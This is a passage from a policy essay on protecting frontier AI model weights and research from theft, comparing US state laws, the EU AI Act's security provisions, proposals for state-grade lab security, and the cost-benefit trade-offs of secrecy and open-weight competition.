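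SB 53 lets each developer choose its own defences, then requires it to follow the plan it has published. Outsiders can check whether it does, but a company can comply with a modest plan. The law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign service secretly copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. This makes SB 53 much less useful for counterintelligence than for public safety.

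SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and New York's law sets the same maximum for a first violation. Neither fine would persuade the company in the example to spend another $1.5 billion. Publicity, or the fear that a broken promise will help someone sue, might be a stronger incentive.

European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, enough to affect the decision. American companies aren't exempt from the duty, since the Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

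Article 55 does not define "adequate" cybersecurity. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, under which each developer states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code does not require a defence against the best-resourced states, so a developer could sign it and still be an easy target for one. Under the code, developers should also report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt.

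Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the European system gives developers too much discretion and that governments lack the technical staff to enforce it. Both problems are especially serious for security, because an inspector has to test a company's plan, not just read it, to find out whether it would stop a spy.

### The case for state-grade security now

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that laboratory security should be a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The gap between $750 million and $2.25 billion illustrates why. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that AI companies handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors, according to Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage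 targets* (2026).

Arnold (2025) makes the case in more detail in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. His best argument is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He also cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which called the leading laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

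Those findings are good evidence of weak defences, but they give little support to Arnold's further claim that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights, since no such theft has been publicly confirmed.

Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. The riskiest models would need audited data centres, government clearances for staff and a new classification system. He describes the cost as a "co-investment" by the government. The term fits here because taxpayers would pay for the part of the benefit they receive.

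He stops short of a state-run project and doubts one is necessary. A publicly owned facility would remove the company's incentive to underspend, but taxpayers would bear the whole cost. The facility would also have to be ready before the models that needed it.

### The case for caution

Strong security can reduce the lead it is meant to protect. In an earlier example, a laboratory had a 20% chance of losing a training method, which would reduce its lead by eight months. If compartments and clearances cut that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls by 0.15 × 8, or 1.2 months. But if they also slow research by 10%, the laboratory loses 1.2 months of progress in a year, which cancels the gain. Without a good measurement of the slowdown, it is unclear whether these measures would help or hurt a particular laboratory.

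High fixed security costs also favour large companies. A developer with $50 billion in revenue can pay for a $1.5 billion security upgrade, while a start-up would have to sell itself or stop working on frontier models. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small developers most of the burden, but they also mean that weaker rules apply to a start-up that makes an important discovery. Public money for shared secure facilities could help, although whoever decided which companies could use them would have considerable power over the industry.

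The worry about secrecy has the most direct evidence. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the Trump administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's framework for reviewing AI models a "de facto" licensing system. The framework was unpublished at the time, and it was unclear which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

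Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing the details of security measures would help spies get around them. That doesn't justify hiding who has to follow the rules or how a company can appeal. Arnold has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy but still thinks the most dangerous models need secrecy. His argument would be easier to accept if Congress or an independent inspector could check what officials did in secret.

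### Short leads and free models

The case against spending much on security is that the lead it protects is short. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites estimates that Chinese AI is only seven to ten months behind American AI. US government testers estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. If rivals will catch up on their own within a year, security that takes three years to build looks like a poor investment.

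The op-ed uses the same estimate to argue the opposite, that unreleased models deserve the most protection. That seems right if the flow of new models continues. A laboratory can stay eight months ahead for many years if it keeps each new model secret for long enough. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, an eight-month lead reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 3.3. The objection is much stronger for last year's model. A company can guard that model less heavily once it has a better one, unless the old one could still do serious harm.

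Rivals' open-weight models, which anyone can download, make theft less valuable because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. Suppose the $10 billion loss in the example assumed that free models were eight months behind, and that lag then shrinks to two months. If losses shrink in proportion, the company's expected loss falls from $3 billion to $750 million. Under the same formula, the best amount for the company to spend on extra security falls from $750 million to nothing. The best amount for the country falls from $2.25 billion to $750 million, so the company would still spend less than is best for the country.

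The gain may be smaller still when the likely thief comes from the country that publishes the best free models, because companies there may have better models they have not released. But test scores can understate the gap if a stolen model has a dangerous skill that the tests don't cover.

The EU's code of practice already exempts developers from its security commitments for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption compares the models' abilities, whereas a similar one in the rescinded American export rule compared the computing used to train them.

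Free models do much less to reduce the value of other secrets. Publishing weights reveals a model's design but usually not the full training recipe or the experiments that failed. It also does not protect customers' conversations, and a new flaw in encryption is equally valuable to a spy whether the best free model is two months behind or ten. A company that faces strong free competition should therefore shift some of its protection from the weights of released models to unreleased models, research methods and discoveries.
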